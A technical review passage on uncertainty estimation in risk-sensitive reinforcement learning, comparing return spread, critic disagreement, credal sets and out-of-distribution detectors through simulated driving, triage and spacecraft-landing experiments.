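Suppose a critic has trained at speeds between 10 and 15 metres per second, and returns get noisier with speed. The gap between its 10% and 90% quantiles is 10 at the lowest training speed and 20 at the highest. If both quantiles continue in straight lines, the gap is 30 at 20 metres per second and zero at 5. These speeds are equally far outside the training range, so the gaps differ only because the critic has continued the trend in the noise. Networks built from the common ReLU units also extrapolate in straight lines once they are far enough from their data.

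The same argument applies to the variance output of a Gaussian critic. The table shows what to expect from all three quantities.

| | Noisy outcomes | Deterministic outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar state | Return spread and Gaussian variance are high, a false alarm. Disagreement is low. | All three are low. |
| Unfamiliar state | Return spread and Gaussian variance depend on extrapolation. Disagreement is high only if the critics extrapolate differently. | Return spread and Gaussian variance are low if the critic takes the state for deterministic, so there is no alarm. Disagreement is high only if the critics extrapolate differently. |

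Hoel and colleagues describe a case that belongs in the top left cell. A car approaches the junction slowly because the car ahead of it has just turned off. In most such cases it will turn too, so the truck can go, but occasionally it drives straight on and causes a collision. The critic gives the action "go" a return variance of 12.0, so any threshold below 12.0 makes the truck stop. The high variance is a good warning about risk but not a sign of unfamiliar conditions, because the traffic came from the training distribution. The strictest threshold they tried cut collisions in familiar traffic from 1.7% to 0.0% of runs and raised the average crossing time from 33 to 61 seconds.

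The missed alarm in the bottom right cell is more dangerous, as when the car creeps forward among unseen cyclists. The spread of predicted returns depends on the critic's estimate of how noisy the state is. This critic predicts no spread, so the state's true noise can't trigger an alarm until it appears in the data.

### Ignorance leaks into the spread

Clements and colleagues, however, citing earlier work by Chua and colleagues, argue that the variance of the quantiles mixes intrinsic randomness with model ignorance in states outside the training data. Each quantile is itself an uncertain estimate, and errors that push different quantiles in different directions change the gaps between them. Return spread may therefore rise in unfamiliar states, which would seem to make it more useful as an alarm.

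How much a critic's errors increase the variance of its predicted returns depends on how correlated the errors are. Suppose the true return is exactly 5 and a critic has 50 quantiles, each off by an independent error with a standard deviation of 4. The expected variance of its quantiles is about 15.7, all of it from model ignorance. If all 50 quantiles share the same error instead, the variance is zero, however large the error is.

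An experiment in the appendix of Clements and colleagues shows that this depends on the network. On a small regression problem, they compared the variation among one network's outputs with that across an ensemble of 20. With 10 units per layer, the outputs were strongly correlated and gave poor uncertainty estimates. With 100 units per layer, the single network came close to the ensemble. This is probably the best evidence that spread within one network can reveal ignorance. However, the training method was designed to sample from a Bayesian posterior, and an ordinary quantile critic has no such mechanism. A designer who used the critic's spread to detect ignorance would be relying on a by-product of the network's width and training.

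Clements and colleagues propose separate estimates. Let y_i(θ) be the prediction for quantile i by a network with weights θ, where θ varies over all the weights that are plausible given the data. Then

epistemic variance = the average over i of Var_θ[y_i(θ)]

aleatoric variance = the variance over i of E_θ[y_i(θ)]

The epistemic term measures how much the prediction for each quantile varies across plausible networks. The aleatoric term is the variance that remains across quantiles after averaging over the networks, which removes their individual errors. This variance is attributed to chance. The two terms add up to the total variance.

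They also prove that a single network's spread is, on average, larger than this aleatoric variance whenever the networks disagree by more than a uniform shift. The excess equals the epistemic variance minus the variance of the networks' average returns. This is why, for the junction with a quiet and a busy model, the variance due to chance is 32 under the law of total variance but only 16 under the formulas of Clements and colleagues. The difference of 16 is their epistemic variance of 20 minus the variance of the average returns, which is 4.

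Sampling many networks is expensive, so Clements and colleagues use two, A and B:

epistemic variance ≈ ½ × the average over i of (y_i(A) − y_i(B))²

aleatoric variance ≈ the covariance over i of y_i(A) and y_i(B)

The covariance works because A and B make independent errors, which cancel on average when multiplied together, leaving the patterns that both networks have learned, such as low returns in the bottom fifth of quantiles.

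Both estimators are unbiased, but the estimates from a single pair of networks can still be far off. At the junction, suppose each network is equally likely to have learned the quiet or the busy model. If both learned the quiet model, both estimates are 0. If both learned the busy model, the estimates are 0 for ignorance and 64 for chance. If they learned different models, the estimates are 40 for ignorance and 0 for chance. Averaged over the four equally likely combinations, the estimates equal the true values of 20 for ignorance and 16 for chance, but no single pair comes close to both. Clements and colleagues show that the estimates get more precise as the number of quantiles grows, provided that the outputs are uncorrelated. Here each network's errors are correlated across a whole block of quantiles, so adding quantiles doesn't help.

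The separation still affected training in their grid with a cliff. Two risk-averse agents applied the same penalty weight, one to the single-network spread and the other to the covariance. Both learned the safe path, but the agent using the single-network spread overestimated the randomness, took longer to find the path and fell more often during training.

In *SENTINEL*, Eriksson, Basu and colleagues (2021) agree that two estimates are needed, but they object to adding the risks from the two sources, which they say is what Clements and colleagues do. Instead they apply one risk measure to each model's return distribution and a second to the resulting scores. When one model in ten gave a crash chance of 10% and the other nine gave zero, the CVaR of the mixture at α = 0.1 was only −1. With CVaR at α = 0.1 for both steps, the pessimistic model scores −100, the others score 10, and the combined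 score is −100. Eriksson and colleagues prove that the additive form is the special case in which the second step is a plain average, which also gives −1 here. Their method accounts for ignorance separately, but still only where the models differ.

### What makes critics disagree

Disagreement between critics is a better candidate for an alarm, because it can shrink as data accumulate. But it will be high in unfamiliar states only if something makes the critics differ there, and different random starting weights may not be enough.

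Osband and colleagues show this with eleven data points, evenly spaced from −1 to 1. The first ten have the value 0 and the last has the value 5. An ensemble whose members differ only in their starting weights fits the points and has almost no variance anywhere. Bootstrapping, which gives each member a random resample of the data, raises the variance to the right of the data because some resamples leave out the 5. Far to the left, the variance stays near zero because the nearby points are 0 in every resample. Similarly, if an agent's data contain no crashes, neither does any resample, so its critics can all predict safe runs in states the data don't cover.

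Osband and colleagues' remedy is the randomised prior function. Each ensemble member's prediction is the sum of a trainable network and a second network with fixed random weights. Where there are data, the trainable network learns to cancel the random one. Elsewhere it cancels it only partly, so the members keep some of their original differences. For linear models with Gaussian noise, Osband and colleagues prove that random priors together with noisy copies of the data produce exact samples from the Bayesian posterior. Their evidence for deep networks is experimental and mostly concerns exploration.

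Good performance in training conditions doesn't show whether the priors make the predicted returns spread out in unfamiliar states. When Hoel and colleagues used this method for their truck, changing the scale of the random networks, even to zero, had a relatively small effect on driving within the training distribution. A designer has to test whether the spread works as a warning in states outside that distribution.

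The usual random networks may also be too simple. In *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) tested a plain ensemble and one with standard random priors on data in separate clusters. Both lost their uncertainty in the gaps between clusters. The standard priors were nearly straight lines, and data on both sides of a gap largely determine a straight line in between.

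The replacement is a wavier random function with a length scale ℓ that the designer sets. Its values at two inputs have a correlation of 0.61 when the inputs are ℓ apart and 0.01 when they are 3ℓ apart. This kept the uncertainty in the gaps. The choice of ℓ is also an explicit assumption about how far experience at one input carries over to another. A designer who measures distance between camera images pixel by pixel could get a large distance for a change of lighting and a small one for a patch of ice.

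### Variances that fail to track ignorance

An approach that needs less computation is dropout, which randomly switches off some of a network's units on each pass. Some researchers treat the variation between passes as a measure of model ignorance. Osband and colleagues' first lemma shows that duplicating the whole dataset doesn't change this variation, because dropout training minimises an average loss, which is the same for one copy of the data as for a million.

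Osband and colleagues call the lemma "somewhat contrived", and exact duplicates are an odd test. But they also give a small example with realistic data, in which a linear network with d units, each kept with probability p, estimates an average. The standard deviation of its prediction is the mean prediction times √((1 − p)/(dp)). With 100 units and p = 0.5, an average return of 10 always has a standard deviation of 1, whether it comes from 20 runs or 20,000. Later methods improve the estimate by tuning the dropout rate to the data, but Osband and colleagues note that there is no guarantee of how quickly it improves.

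Their second lemma concerns critics that learn from each other's predictions. A critic seldom trains on complete returns. It usually trains on a Bellman target, which is the next reward plus the discounted prediction for the next state. Suppose an approach road leads to a bridge with no reward on the way, and the agent's belief about the value at the bridge, Y, has mean m and standard deviation 50. Without discounting, its belief about the approach road, X, should be the same. But if the designer fits X with the squared error and treats X and Y as independent, the expected loss is

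E[(X − Y)²] = (μ − m)² + σ² + 50²

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of X. The minimum is at μ = m and σ = 0, so the approach road gets the right average and no uncertainty at all. An alarm based on σ would then sound only on the bridge, when it might be too late to brake.

Osband and colleagues concede that the lemma may be little more than advice against using the squared loss in this setting, but they add that most methods of this type used that loss. In their ensemble, each member trains on its own target. A member that expects −50 at the bridge also expects −50 on the approach road, so disagreement about the bridge carries over to the road. *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search* describes another method, the uncertainty Bellman equation of O'Donoghue and colleagues, which is used to learn an upper bound on the variance.

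In *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2022), the critic adds up local uncertainties along the route much as it adds up rewards. If the local variance is 2,500 at the bridge and zero on the approach road, and the discount factor is 0.9, the critic assigns the approach road a variance of 0.9² × 2,500 = 2,025, or a standard deviation of 45. The accuracy of this result depends on the accuracy of the local estimates.

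Many ensembles share targets instead. In the agent that Clements and colleagues built, networks A and B both train on the main critic's targets, so they measure what Clements and colleagues call "one-step" uncertainty. If the main critic wrongly predicts 10 for the bridge, A and B both learn to predict 10 for the approach road, and the match between them hides the error. Clements and colleagues still find the estimate useful for exploration, where it picks out actions the agent has rarely tried, but it is not enough for a warning that must come before the car reaches the bridge.

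Separate targets can also destabilise learning. Diaz-Bone and colleagues show that when each member trains on its own target, the difference between its random prior at one state and at the next acts like noise in the reward. They split the critic into separate parts for learning the reward and the uncertainty, which improved both in a simulated pole swing-up task.

### When the critics are wrong together

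Critics with the same architecture and similar training data can make the same error, and their disagreement doesn't measure it. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds the squared distance between the ensemble's prediction and the training target to the measure of Clements and colleagues. If ten critics all predict 10 and the target is −100, their disagreement is zero but the squared distance is 12,100. The method uses the sum to choose which past experiences an agent should learn from again. An agent can't use it to check an action before taking it, because no target exists until the outcome arrives.

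Disagreement between critics can fail to detect a change in dynamics, even when the critics are diverse and have good priors. A critic's output depends only on the state and action it receives. Suppose the state consists of the positions, speeds and headings of nearby vehicles, as it did for Hoel and colleagues' truck, and the road is icy. Just before braking, the inputs can be identical to those on a dry road, in which case every critic gives the same output as it would there and the disagreement is unchanged.

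Hoel and colleagues tested their alarm on a different kind of change, cars that drove faster than any in training. Speed is one of the inputs, so the critics could respond to it. The test therefore supports a claim about unfamiliar inputs, but it didn't cover hidden changes in friction or load. Once the truck starts to skid, its speed and heading may become unusual and the critics may begin to disagree. To warn earlier, the agent would have to sense the ice, or brake gently and compare the result with its predictions.

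### Training the spread to widen

The ordinary loss does not widen the predicted return distribution outside the training data, but a designer can add a term that does. Stachowicz and Levine include such a term in RACER. It trains the critic to predict spread-out returns for actions beyond the agent's current limits and concentrated returns for actions within them.

This makes return spread a signal of unfamiliarity by design, which a risk-averse agent can use without a separate alarm. Suppose the added term makes the predicted return for an untried action uniform between −100 and 10. The CVaR at α = 0.1 is then −94.5, and the agent avoids the action even though its data contain no crash. As with a Wasserstein ball, the designer still has to include the return from a crash in the range of possible returns.

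Return spread now mixes chance and ignorance, as the CVaR of a mixture of models does, so the agent can't use it to tell whether a cautious trial would help. The term can also distort predictions for familiar actions. Suppose a familiar action crashes 10% of the time, and the critic's loss gives equal weight to fitting the data and to lowering the entropy, a measure of how spread out a prediction is. If the only outcomes are a crash and a safe run, the loss is lowest when the critic predicts a crash chance of about 2%. The CVaR at α = 0.1 then rises from the correct −100 to about −13, so the agent is less cautious about a risk it has measured well.

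The widening also covers only the kinds of unfamiliarity that the designer samples during training. The designer can easily sample actions beyond the current speed limit, but these don't include driving on ice at a permitted speed. If the critic's inputs on ice are the same as on a dry road, its predicted distribution stays just as narrow.

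## Controlled experiments: agents facing a danger missing from their data

The theory predicts that a risk-averse agent guards against the bad outcomes in its model but not those missing from its data. Simulations can test this directly because the experimenter controls both the true danger and how much of it the agent sees.

### A road with no recorded crashes

Löhr and colleagues tested it with a car that has to reach a goal on a small grid. The direct road takes 8 steps and crosses three hazard cells, each of which causes a crash with probability 10%, so about 27% of drives along it end in a crash. A 26-step detour never leads to a crash. The agent loses 1 point per step and 8 for a crash, which ends the drive, and gains 40 for reaching the goal. The direct road returns 20.4 on average and the detour always returns 14. If an agent knew these odds, it would take the road to maximise its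 average return, but the detour to maximise CVaR at α = 0.1, because the worst tenth of drives along the road are all crashes, with returns of roughly −11.

The agents don't know the true crash probabilities, so they plan from a fixed record that contains 1,000 crash-free passes over every ordinary cell but only k passes over each hazard cell, with k between 1 and 50. One agent treats the observed crash frequency in each cell as its true crash probability and maximises its average return. Another uses the same frequencies but maximises CVaR at α = 0.1. The third also maximises CVaR at α = 0.1, but uses a credal set, which contains the crash probabilities that fit each cell's record at least 15% as well as the best-fitting value, and plans for the worst of them. Löhr and colleagues generated 150 records for each k, and each agent drove its planned route 1,000 times per record.

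The average-return agent crashed in 27% of drives. The CVaR agent without a credal set drove into the hazard when its data contained no crashes there, and switched to the detour as the number of recorded crashes grew. The agent with the credal set took the detour at every k and never crashed.

The second agent makes its mistake because, with no crash on record, it predicts a return of 32 along the road with no spread, so the CVaR is 32 at every α. If it instead estimated the chance of a crash on the road at some q below 10%, the CVaR would be about 32 − 430q, which is less than the detour's 14 once q passes about 4%. One crash in 20 passes over a single cell is therefore enough to make the agent take the detour, even though it suggests a much smaller risk than the true 27%.

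On this map, the failure mostly affects agents with very few observations. An agent that passes over one hazard cell ten times has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of never seeing the danger, but the road crosses three of these cells. The chance of seeing no danger in any of the three is 73% after one pass over each, 28% after four and 4% after ten. The hazard is two cells wide, so the agent has some choice of path, and its chance of finding one with no observed danger is a little higher.

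### Searching for lucky cells

More data may not fix the problem quickly, as a second map in the same paper shows. The map has over 8,000 open cells, and a belt of 329 hazard cells, twelve rows deep, lies across the short route. Each hazard cell causes a crash with probability 1.2%. The short route crashes in about 13.5% of drives and returns 169.4 on average, compared with 164 for the detour.

With up to 67 passes over each hazard cell, the CVaR agent without a credal set took the short route, like the average-return agent. At 90 passes it still crossed the belt in 73% of the records, and it was safe only from 167 passes on. The agent with the credal set took the detour from the first pass.

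At 67 passes per cell, the record contains about 329 × 67 × 0.012 ≈ 265 crashes in the belt. Löhr and colleagues explain that the agent becomes safe once it has observed enough crashes, but 265 is already a large number. The likelier reason is that the agent estimates each cell separately and then searches for the best route. After 67 passes, 45% of hazard cells still have no recorded crashes, by luck. A route fixed in advance through twelve cells would be crash-free in only about one record in 16,000. But the rows average 27 cells and the car can move diagonally, so a search will usually find a route through crash-free cells. After 167 passes, only 13% of the cells are crash-free, and such a route is much harder to find.

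This is worse than ordinary bad luck because an agent that optimises over a model seeks out the places where the model is wrong in its favour, and a risk measure computed from the same model doesn't correct for that. The agent would have avoided the belt if it had treated all the hazard cells as one kind of surface, because it would then have estimated a single crash rate of about 1.2% from some 22,000 passes. A neural network shares at least some information between similar states, so a learned critic might do better than this agent, which treats each cell separately. The improvement would depend on whether the critic grouped the right states together.

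### What the credal set responds to

After one clean pass over a cell, the credal set allows a crash probability of up to 85%. The limit falls to 21% after eight clean passes and 9% after twenty. Since the agent's plan depends only on these counts, it would take the same detour if the hazard cells were harmless. It would then give up 18 points on every drive until it had enough clean passes, which by a rough calculation is about 80 over each cell. The experiment measures the benefit of this caution when the cells are dangerous.

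The protection also depends on how well the agent knows the alternative. After 1,000 clean passes, the limit for an ordinary cell is 0.19%, which adds up to a worst-case crash chance of 4.6% over the 25 cells between start and goal on the detour. Löhr and colleagues point out that the agent prefers the detour only if it has sampled these cells often enough. If it had only 20 clean passes over every cell on the map, its worst-case crash chance would be about 48% on the direct road and 91% on the detour, because the detour has more cells. It would then probably choose the direct road, despite the hazard there. A credal set of this kind steers the agent away from cells with little data, which helps if the danger is in those cells.

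Ordinary cells on this map can't cause a crash, so the 0% crash rate reflects which route the agent chose. It doesn't estimate how often a cautious agent crashes.

### Patients missing from the training data

Löhr and colleagues also simulated a triage task, in which a learner decides whether to send a patient home, treat them for flu or admit them to intensive care. The worst error, with a penalty of 20, is to send home a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Admitting a healthy patient to intensive care has a penalty of 8. The learner makes single decisions instead of planning a sequence, but the experiment varies the missing data more directly. Some septic patients have unusual symptoms, and the experimenters varied how many of these patients appeared in training, from 0 to 120.

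One of the learners used SQwash, a training method that averages only the worst fraction of losses in each batch and so builds CVaR into training. It avoided the catastrophic errors whenever the training data contained any unusual sepsis cases. When the data contained none, it failed in the same way as an ordinary learner. The method with a credal set performed about the same however many of these cases the data contained, with an average loss of 6.4 to 6.9 over the worst tenth of patients.

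With about six unusual sepsis patients in training, the credal method lowered the average cost over the worst tenth from the ordinary learner's 10.2 to 6.7, but raised the average cost over all patients from 1.63 to 1.97. Applying the CVaR decision rule directly to the ordinary learner's probabilities also reduced the worst costs, but it admitted nearly everybody to intensive care and roughly tripled the average cost. With 30 such patients in training, most of the differences between the methods disappeared.

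The gap in the training data was of a kind that the credal method is well suited to detect. The method measures how many training patients resemble the new one, and it found little evidence about the unusual septic patients because they lay far from most of the others. The training data also contained healthy patients with unusual symptoms. If the septic patients had closely resembled those, the method would have counted many similar patients, nearly all of them healthy, and its credal set would have stayed narrow.

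A further test used microscope images of tissue, corrupted at five levels of severity. The credal method's CVaR of the loss was at least as good as that of two methods trained to optimise CVaR, and its lead grew with severity. But the lead grew much less under the Brier score, which has an upper limit, than under the logarithmic loss, which can grow without limit when a prediction is confident and wrong. The result is also less impressive because a predictor that gave every class the same probability, whatever the image, did well on CVaR too. A predictor can therefore get a good CVaR without favouring any class, so the average loss has to be reported as well.

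### A truck and faster cars

In an older experiment that more closely resembles driving, Hoel and colleagues trained agents to take a 12-metre truck across a simulated junction where obstacles hid the crossing traffic. The agents earned 10 points for crossing and lost 10 for a collision.

In sparse traffic, agents trained to maximise the average return collided in 10.8% of test runs. Agents trained with CVaR at α = 0.5 collided in 0.1%, but their average crossing time was 24.0 seconds, compared with 15.8 for the average-return agents. The average-return agents drove through at full speed if they saw no other vehicle, while the CVaR agents slowed down enough to stop if one appeared. In an example that Hoel and colleagues examined, both agents predicted a small probability of a negative return, but only the CVaR agent acted on it.

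This is strong evidence that CVaR training works against a danger the agent has sampled. But the size of the improvement depends partly on the reward. Future rewards lose 5% of their value per second, so the extra 8.2 seconds make a crossing worth about a third less, while the penalty for a collision is no larger than the reward for a crossing. An agent that accepts a collision in one run out of ten is following the incentives this reward creates. A larger collision penalty might have made the average-return agent more careful too. Hoel and colleagues considered this but warned that rewards of very different sizes can disrupt training.

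The experimenters then raised the top speed of crossing cars in steps from 15 metres per second, the limit in training, to 25. A car 75 metres away arrives after 5 seconds at 15 metres per second and after 3 at 25. The truck started close to the junction with a clear view, so that hidden traffic would not affect the result. Without a safeguard, collisions rose significantly as the cars got faster. The safeguard made the truck stop before the junction, if it could, when critic disagreement exceeded a threshold. With a strict enough threshold, collisions stayed near zero, but more runs timed out because the truck had not crossed after 100 seconds.

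The test with faster cars didn't include the two safeguards based on intrinsic randomness, so the two results together don't prove that CVaR handles chance, fails under distribution shift and needs critic disagreement to work there.

| Safeguard | Collisions in traffic like that in training | Collisions with faster cars |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8% (sparse traffic), 0.9% to 4.0% (dense traffic) | Rise significantly |
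| CVaR training | 0.1% (sparse, α = 0.5), 0.2% (dense, α = 0.1) | Not reported |
| Threshold on return spread | Down to 0.0% at the strictest setting (dense) | Not reported |
| Threshold on critic disagreement | Slightly fewer than without it | Near zero, with more timeouts |

The CVaR-trained truck might have done well with the faster cars, since leaving room to stop helps with many dangers. It might also have misjudged the gaps as badly as the others, since it learned from the same traffic. The test also doesn't show that return spread would have failed as a warning signal. There are theoretical reasons to distrust it, but someone would have to run the two missing comparisons to find out.

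A designer can adjust the thresholds for changed conditions after training, whereas every new α requires retraining. Critic disagreement also helped somewhat in familiar traffic. With only a moderate threshold on return spread, 0.3% of dense-traffic runs ended in collisions. Adding a threshold on disagreement reduced this to 0.0% but raised the average crossing time from 47.2 to 48.9 seconds. Hoel and colleagues suggest that critics still disagree about situations that were rare in training.

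### Shift that the agent brings on itself

These experiments applied the risk measure and the allowance for model ignorance separately. The offline method 1R2R combines them by learning several models from a fixed dataset, mixing their predictions and applying a risk measure to the mixture at every step. An action therefore loses value if its outcome is noisy or if the models disagree about it.

Rigter and colleagues illustrate this with a single decision, in which the agent picks a number as its action. The highest predicted average is at 1, where there are no data. Among the actions the data cover, 0.4 has the best average but noisy outcomes. Maximising a single risk measure, CVaR at α = 0.1, leads the agent away from both kinds of uncertainty to −0.35, which is inside the data and has less noisy outcomes.

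They also prove a result for a simple case in which each model predicts a normal distribution for the next state with standard deviation σ_A, the models' means are normally distributed with standard deviation σ_E, and the value is a linear function of the next state with slope K. The variance of that value is then K²(σ_A² + σ_E²). At α = 0.1, the CVaR of a normal distribution is its mean minus 1.755 standard deviations. With K = 1, σ_A = 3 and σ_E = 4, the total standard deviation is 5, so the agent subtracts 8.8 points from the mean, the same amount it would subtract if all the variation came from chance.

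The method again allows for ignorance only where its models disagree. Rigter and colleagues assume that disagreement is high outside the data, as it is in their example. They report strong results on deterministic benchmarks and better results than earlier risk-sensitive offline methods in random environments. Both results support the method for the problem it addresses, in which a policy leaves its data by choosing unfamiliar actions. An agent can avoid that kind of shift by keeping to familiar actions, but those actions may be dangerous if the road itself has changed.

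### A task with no chance in it

Experiments can also separate chance from ignorance by removing chance. In *DRL-ORA*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2023) used the knapsack problem, in which an agent chooses from 50 items to maximize total value within a weight limit. Nothing in the problem is random, so the agent could learn whatever it is uncertain about.

The task had no intrinsic randomness, so an agent that had learned the return distribution perfectly would predict a single value for each choice, and α would make no difference. But in the experiment, a distributional agent at α = 1, which ignores risk, earned clearly more reward during training than one at α = 0.1. The spread that the cautious agent was avoiding must therefore have come from the learning process, which fits the argument that errors end up in the quantiles of a single critic. Avoiding this spread reduced the agent's reward,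 and Wu and colleagues conclude that less risk aversion suits tasks of this kind.

The paper's own method, DRL-ORA, applies a separate risk measure to the differences between critics and adjusts the level of that measure during training. It beat the fixed levels of α. Its lead over an earlier adaptive method had an effect size of 0.544, meaning it scored higher in about 77% of paired comparisons. However, the knapsack problem contains no hidden harm. Packing a poor item only loses some value, so the result concerns efficient learning and provides little evidence for or against a safety claim.

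Wu and colleagues do report collisions in a second task, where a small simulated drone flies between obstacles:

| Agent | Collisions with 2 obstacles | With 6 obstacles | With 12 obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributional, α = 1 | 4% | 10% | 25% |
| Distributional, α = 0.5 | 5% | 15% | 32% |
| DRL-ORA with CVaR | 6% | 13% | 28% |

The agent with the risk-averse setting collided more often than the risk-neutral one at every density. With 500 test flights per figure, the gaps at 6 and 12 obstacles are too large to be explained by chance in the test flights alone, though a second round of training might have changed them. DRL-ORA reached the target more often than the other two agents, with 64% of flights successful at the highest density against 52% at α = 1, but it also collided more often than the risk-neutral agent. A lower α doesn't guarantee fewer collisions because it raises the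 average of the worst returns that the critic predicts, and a drone can get a poor return by being slow as well as by hitting something.

### What small simulations can settle

The driving grid is a counterexample to the claim that maximising CVaR protects an agent from every danger, including dangers missing from its data. The grid is simple enough for a reader to check every step of the failure by hand, which would be impossible with a real vehicle.

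Some of the arithmetic also applies to real systems, for any hazard whose crash rate a designer can guess. If passes over the hazard are independent, an agent needs about 29 of them to have a 95% chance of recording at least one crash when the crash rate is 10% per pass, about 250 when it is 1.2%, and about 3,000 when it is 0.1%.

The crash rates don't apply outside these experiments because they depend on numbers the experimenters chose, such as the length of the detour or the penalty for a crash. Hoel and colleagues also made the other cars ignore the truck, to cause more collisions and make differences between policies easier to see. A collision rate of 0.1% under those rules is useful for comparing two training methods, but it doesn't predict how often a truck would collide on a real road.

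These tests were also easy for the agents in one respect, because every unfamiliar danger the experimenters introduced was visible in what the agent could observe: a cell with few passes, a patient with unusual symptoms, a blurred image, a fast car. If ice formed on the detour of the driving grid after the record was complete, the record would still contain 1,000 clean passes over every cell there, and the credal set would still allow a crash chance of at most 0.19% per cell. Even the most cautious of the three agents would therefore take the icy detour.

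## Detection tests: spread and disagreement as alarms for changed conditions

An agent that unknowingly takes an icy road might still notice, once on it, that conditions have changed. Researchers test alarms for such changes by altering a simulated world partway through a run and checking whether some signal rises. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared eight detectors on nine kinds of change in a game where the agent lands a small spacecraft.

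### What the scores measure

A detector gives each time step a score, which should be higher when conditions have changed. The area under the ROC curve, or AUROC, is the probability that a random step from changed conditions scores higher than a random step from normal ones. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. AUROC doesn't depend on an alarm threshold, so it measures how well a detector ranks steps but not whether an alarm would go off.

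A detector raises an alarm when spread or disagreement exceeds a threshold chosen by the designer. The false alarm rate is the share of normal steps that trigger an alarm. Benchmarks often report this rate at the threshold that catches 95% of changed steps, where a detector no better than chance would also flag about 95% of normal steps. Detection delay is the number of steps between the change and the first alarm. If a run ends without an alarm, the delay is counted as all the steps remaining after the change.

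A detector with a fairly high AUROC can still be a poor alarm. Suppose its scores follow one normal distribution under normal conditions and another with the same standard deviation under changed conditions, and the AUROC is 0.874. A threshold that only 1% of normal steps exceed then catches about 24% of changed steps. If steps were independent, that threshold would also raise at least one false alarm in 99% of 500-step runs under normal conditions.

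Scores can also drift when conditions have not changed. Mittag and colleagues took landings without any change and labelled them as though a change had begun a third of the way through. Five of the eight detectors, including the one based on disagreement, had AUROCs between 0.64 and 0.68 on this fictitious change, and another reached 0.81. To remove the drift, they compare each changed step with the same time step of a clean run from the same random seed. Their AUROCs and false alarm rates below all use this comparison.

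### Eight detectors and a spacecraft

OOD-RL-Bench uses an ordinary agent that maximises its average return. Mittag and colleagues fitted the detectors to 30 clean runs of up to 500 steps, then tested them on 20 runs for each kind of change. The change always began at step 166.

Five of the changes affect observations: random noise, readings that drop to zero, readings shuffled in time, a jump to a new range of values, and a delay. The experimenters applied these to the recordings after each run, so the agent never acted on a corrupted reading. The other four affect the live simulation: an engine sticks, every movement grows by a constant factor, movements grow only when the main engine fires, or movements grow gradually over 200 steps.

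The disagreement score in this benchmark is the variance among the predictions of several dynamics models, not critics. Each model is a network trained on a different resample of the clean data to predict the next state from the current state and action. A second detector, based on prediction error, also uses an ensemble of dynamics models. It samples possible next states from them and measures the distance from the actual next state to the nearest sample.

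| Detector | Mean AUROC | False alarms when catching 95% of changed steps | Mean delay in steps (maximum 334) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 0.874 | 38% | 272 |
| Time-series features (averages, trends and similar statistics over a short window) | 0.839 | 38% | 49 |
| Density (how rare the state is in clean data) | 0.730 | 61% | 163 |
| Disagreement among dynamics models | 0.720 | 64% | 132 |

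The other four detectors had mean AUROCs from 0.495 to 0.705, so disagreement came fourth of eight. It was well behind prediction error, although both use ensembles of dynamics models, probably because disagreement depends only on the current state and action, while prediction error also uses what happened next. If an engine suddenly becomes twice as strong, the agent first fires it in a familiar state, where the models agree as closely as before. Their disagreement can rise only after the craft has reached an unusual state. Similarly, disagreement among critics on an icy road can rise only after the vehicle has reached an unusual state.

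Mittag and colleagues report averages and ranges for disagreement, but not an AUROC for each change. At the threshold that caught 95% of changed steps, disagreement's false alarm rate ranged from 6% for the easiest change to 94% for the hardest, which is no better than chance.

For four of the five changes to observations, the best detector had an AUROC above 0.99. The fifth, delayed readings, was much harder to detect, with a best AUROC of 0.697, because each delayed reading is an ordinary state. Among the changes to the simulation, the best AUROC was 0.927 for larger movements, 0.919 for the stuck engine, 0.869 for the gradual change and 0.636 for a change in the effect of the main engine alone.

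The density detector did best on the stuck engine, with an average delay of 45 steps. Mittag and colleagues caution that it does not identify the fault. It responds to the unusual states that a stuck engine soon drives the craft into. Such an alarm comes after the fault has begun to affect the craft, so it may not leave time for a fallback.

Detection also depends on the size of the change. The prediction-error detector had an AUROC of 0.927 when movements were 2.2 times their normal size, but only 0.608 when they were 15% larger than normal. The benchmark doesn't measure how often the craft crashes after each change, so its results can't show whether the changes that detectors miss are harmless. Mittag and colleagues acknowledge that the results also come from a single game and a single trained policy.

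### Earlier benchmarks

Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, trace the field back to a few small tests. The 2021 benchmark of Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro shifted the dynamics of two simple balancing tasks by changing gravity, and shifted the observations in the video game Pong by adding noise to the images. One detector from that work uses DropConnect, a variant of dropout that removes connections instead of units. In *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025) tested this detector on four tasks with changed physics, and its AUROC ranged from 0.55 to 0.75.

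Another 2021 benchmark, by Danesh and Fern, introduced a detector that uses a quantile network to predict future states. Its score is the gap between those predictions and the states that follow, not the spread of returns. In 2023 Haider and colleagues proposed the prediction-error detector that later had the highest mean AUROC in OOD-RL-Bench.

Nasvytis and colleagues objected that these tests mostly used changes that were either independent from step to step or constant, such as a new value for gravity. Dust on a robot's camera lens causes errors that persist from one reading to the next. In their own tests, the agent learned to cope with noise that was present from the start. At a random moment, the noise became correlated over time but stayed the same size. In one set of tests they applied the noise to observations, and in another they applied it to the underlying state, which changes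 the dynamics.

Prediction error detected these changes only slightly better than chance, with an average AUROC of 0.59 for observations and 0.57 for dynamics. The paper's own detector, DEXTER, which computes time-series features over the last ten steps, had the highest AUROC in 17 of 18 tests with observation noise and 11 of 12 with state noise, though some of those scores were barely above 0.5 in a simulated robot arm. Neither detector uses return spread or critic disagreement.

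In Nasvytis and colleagues' results on the older kinds of change, prediction error could rank changed conditions above normal ones and still fail as an alarm. When a strong outside force acted on the robot arm, prediction error had an AUROC of 0.98. But when they turned the scores into an alarm, with a threshold meant to give false alarms in 1% of clean runs, the average detection time was 200.8 steps. That is about the full length of a run, so the alarm almost never went off. On a cart balancing a pole, the same kind of force set off the alarm after about one step.

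OOD-RL-Bench has since added disagreement among dynamics models and the comparison with clean runs at the same time step. It also supports the suggestion Nasvytis and colleagues drew from their mixed results that designers should combine detectors. Time-series features did best on three of the benchmark's changes to observations, and prediction error did best on three of its four changes to dynamics.

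### Return spread is missing from the tests

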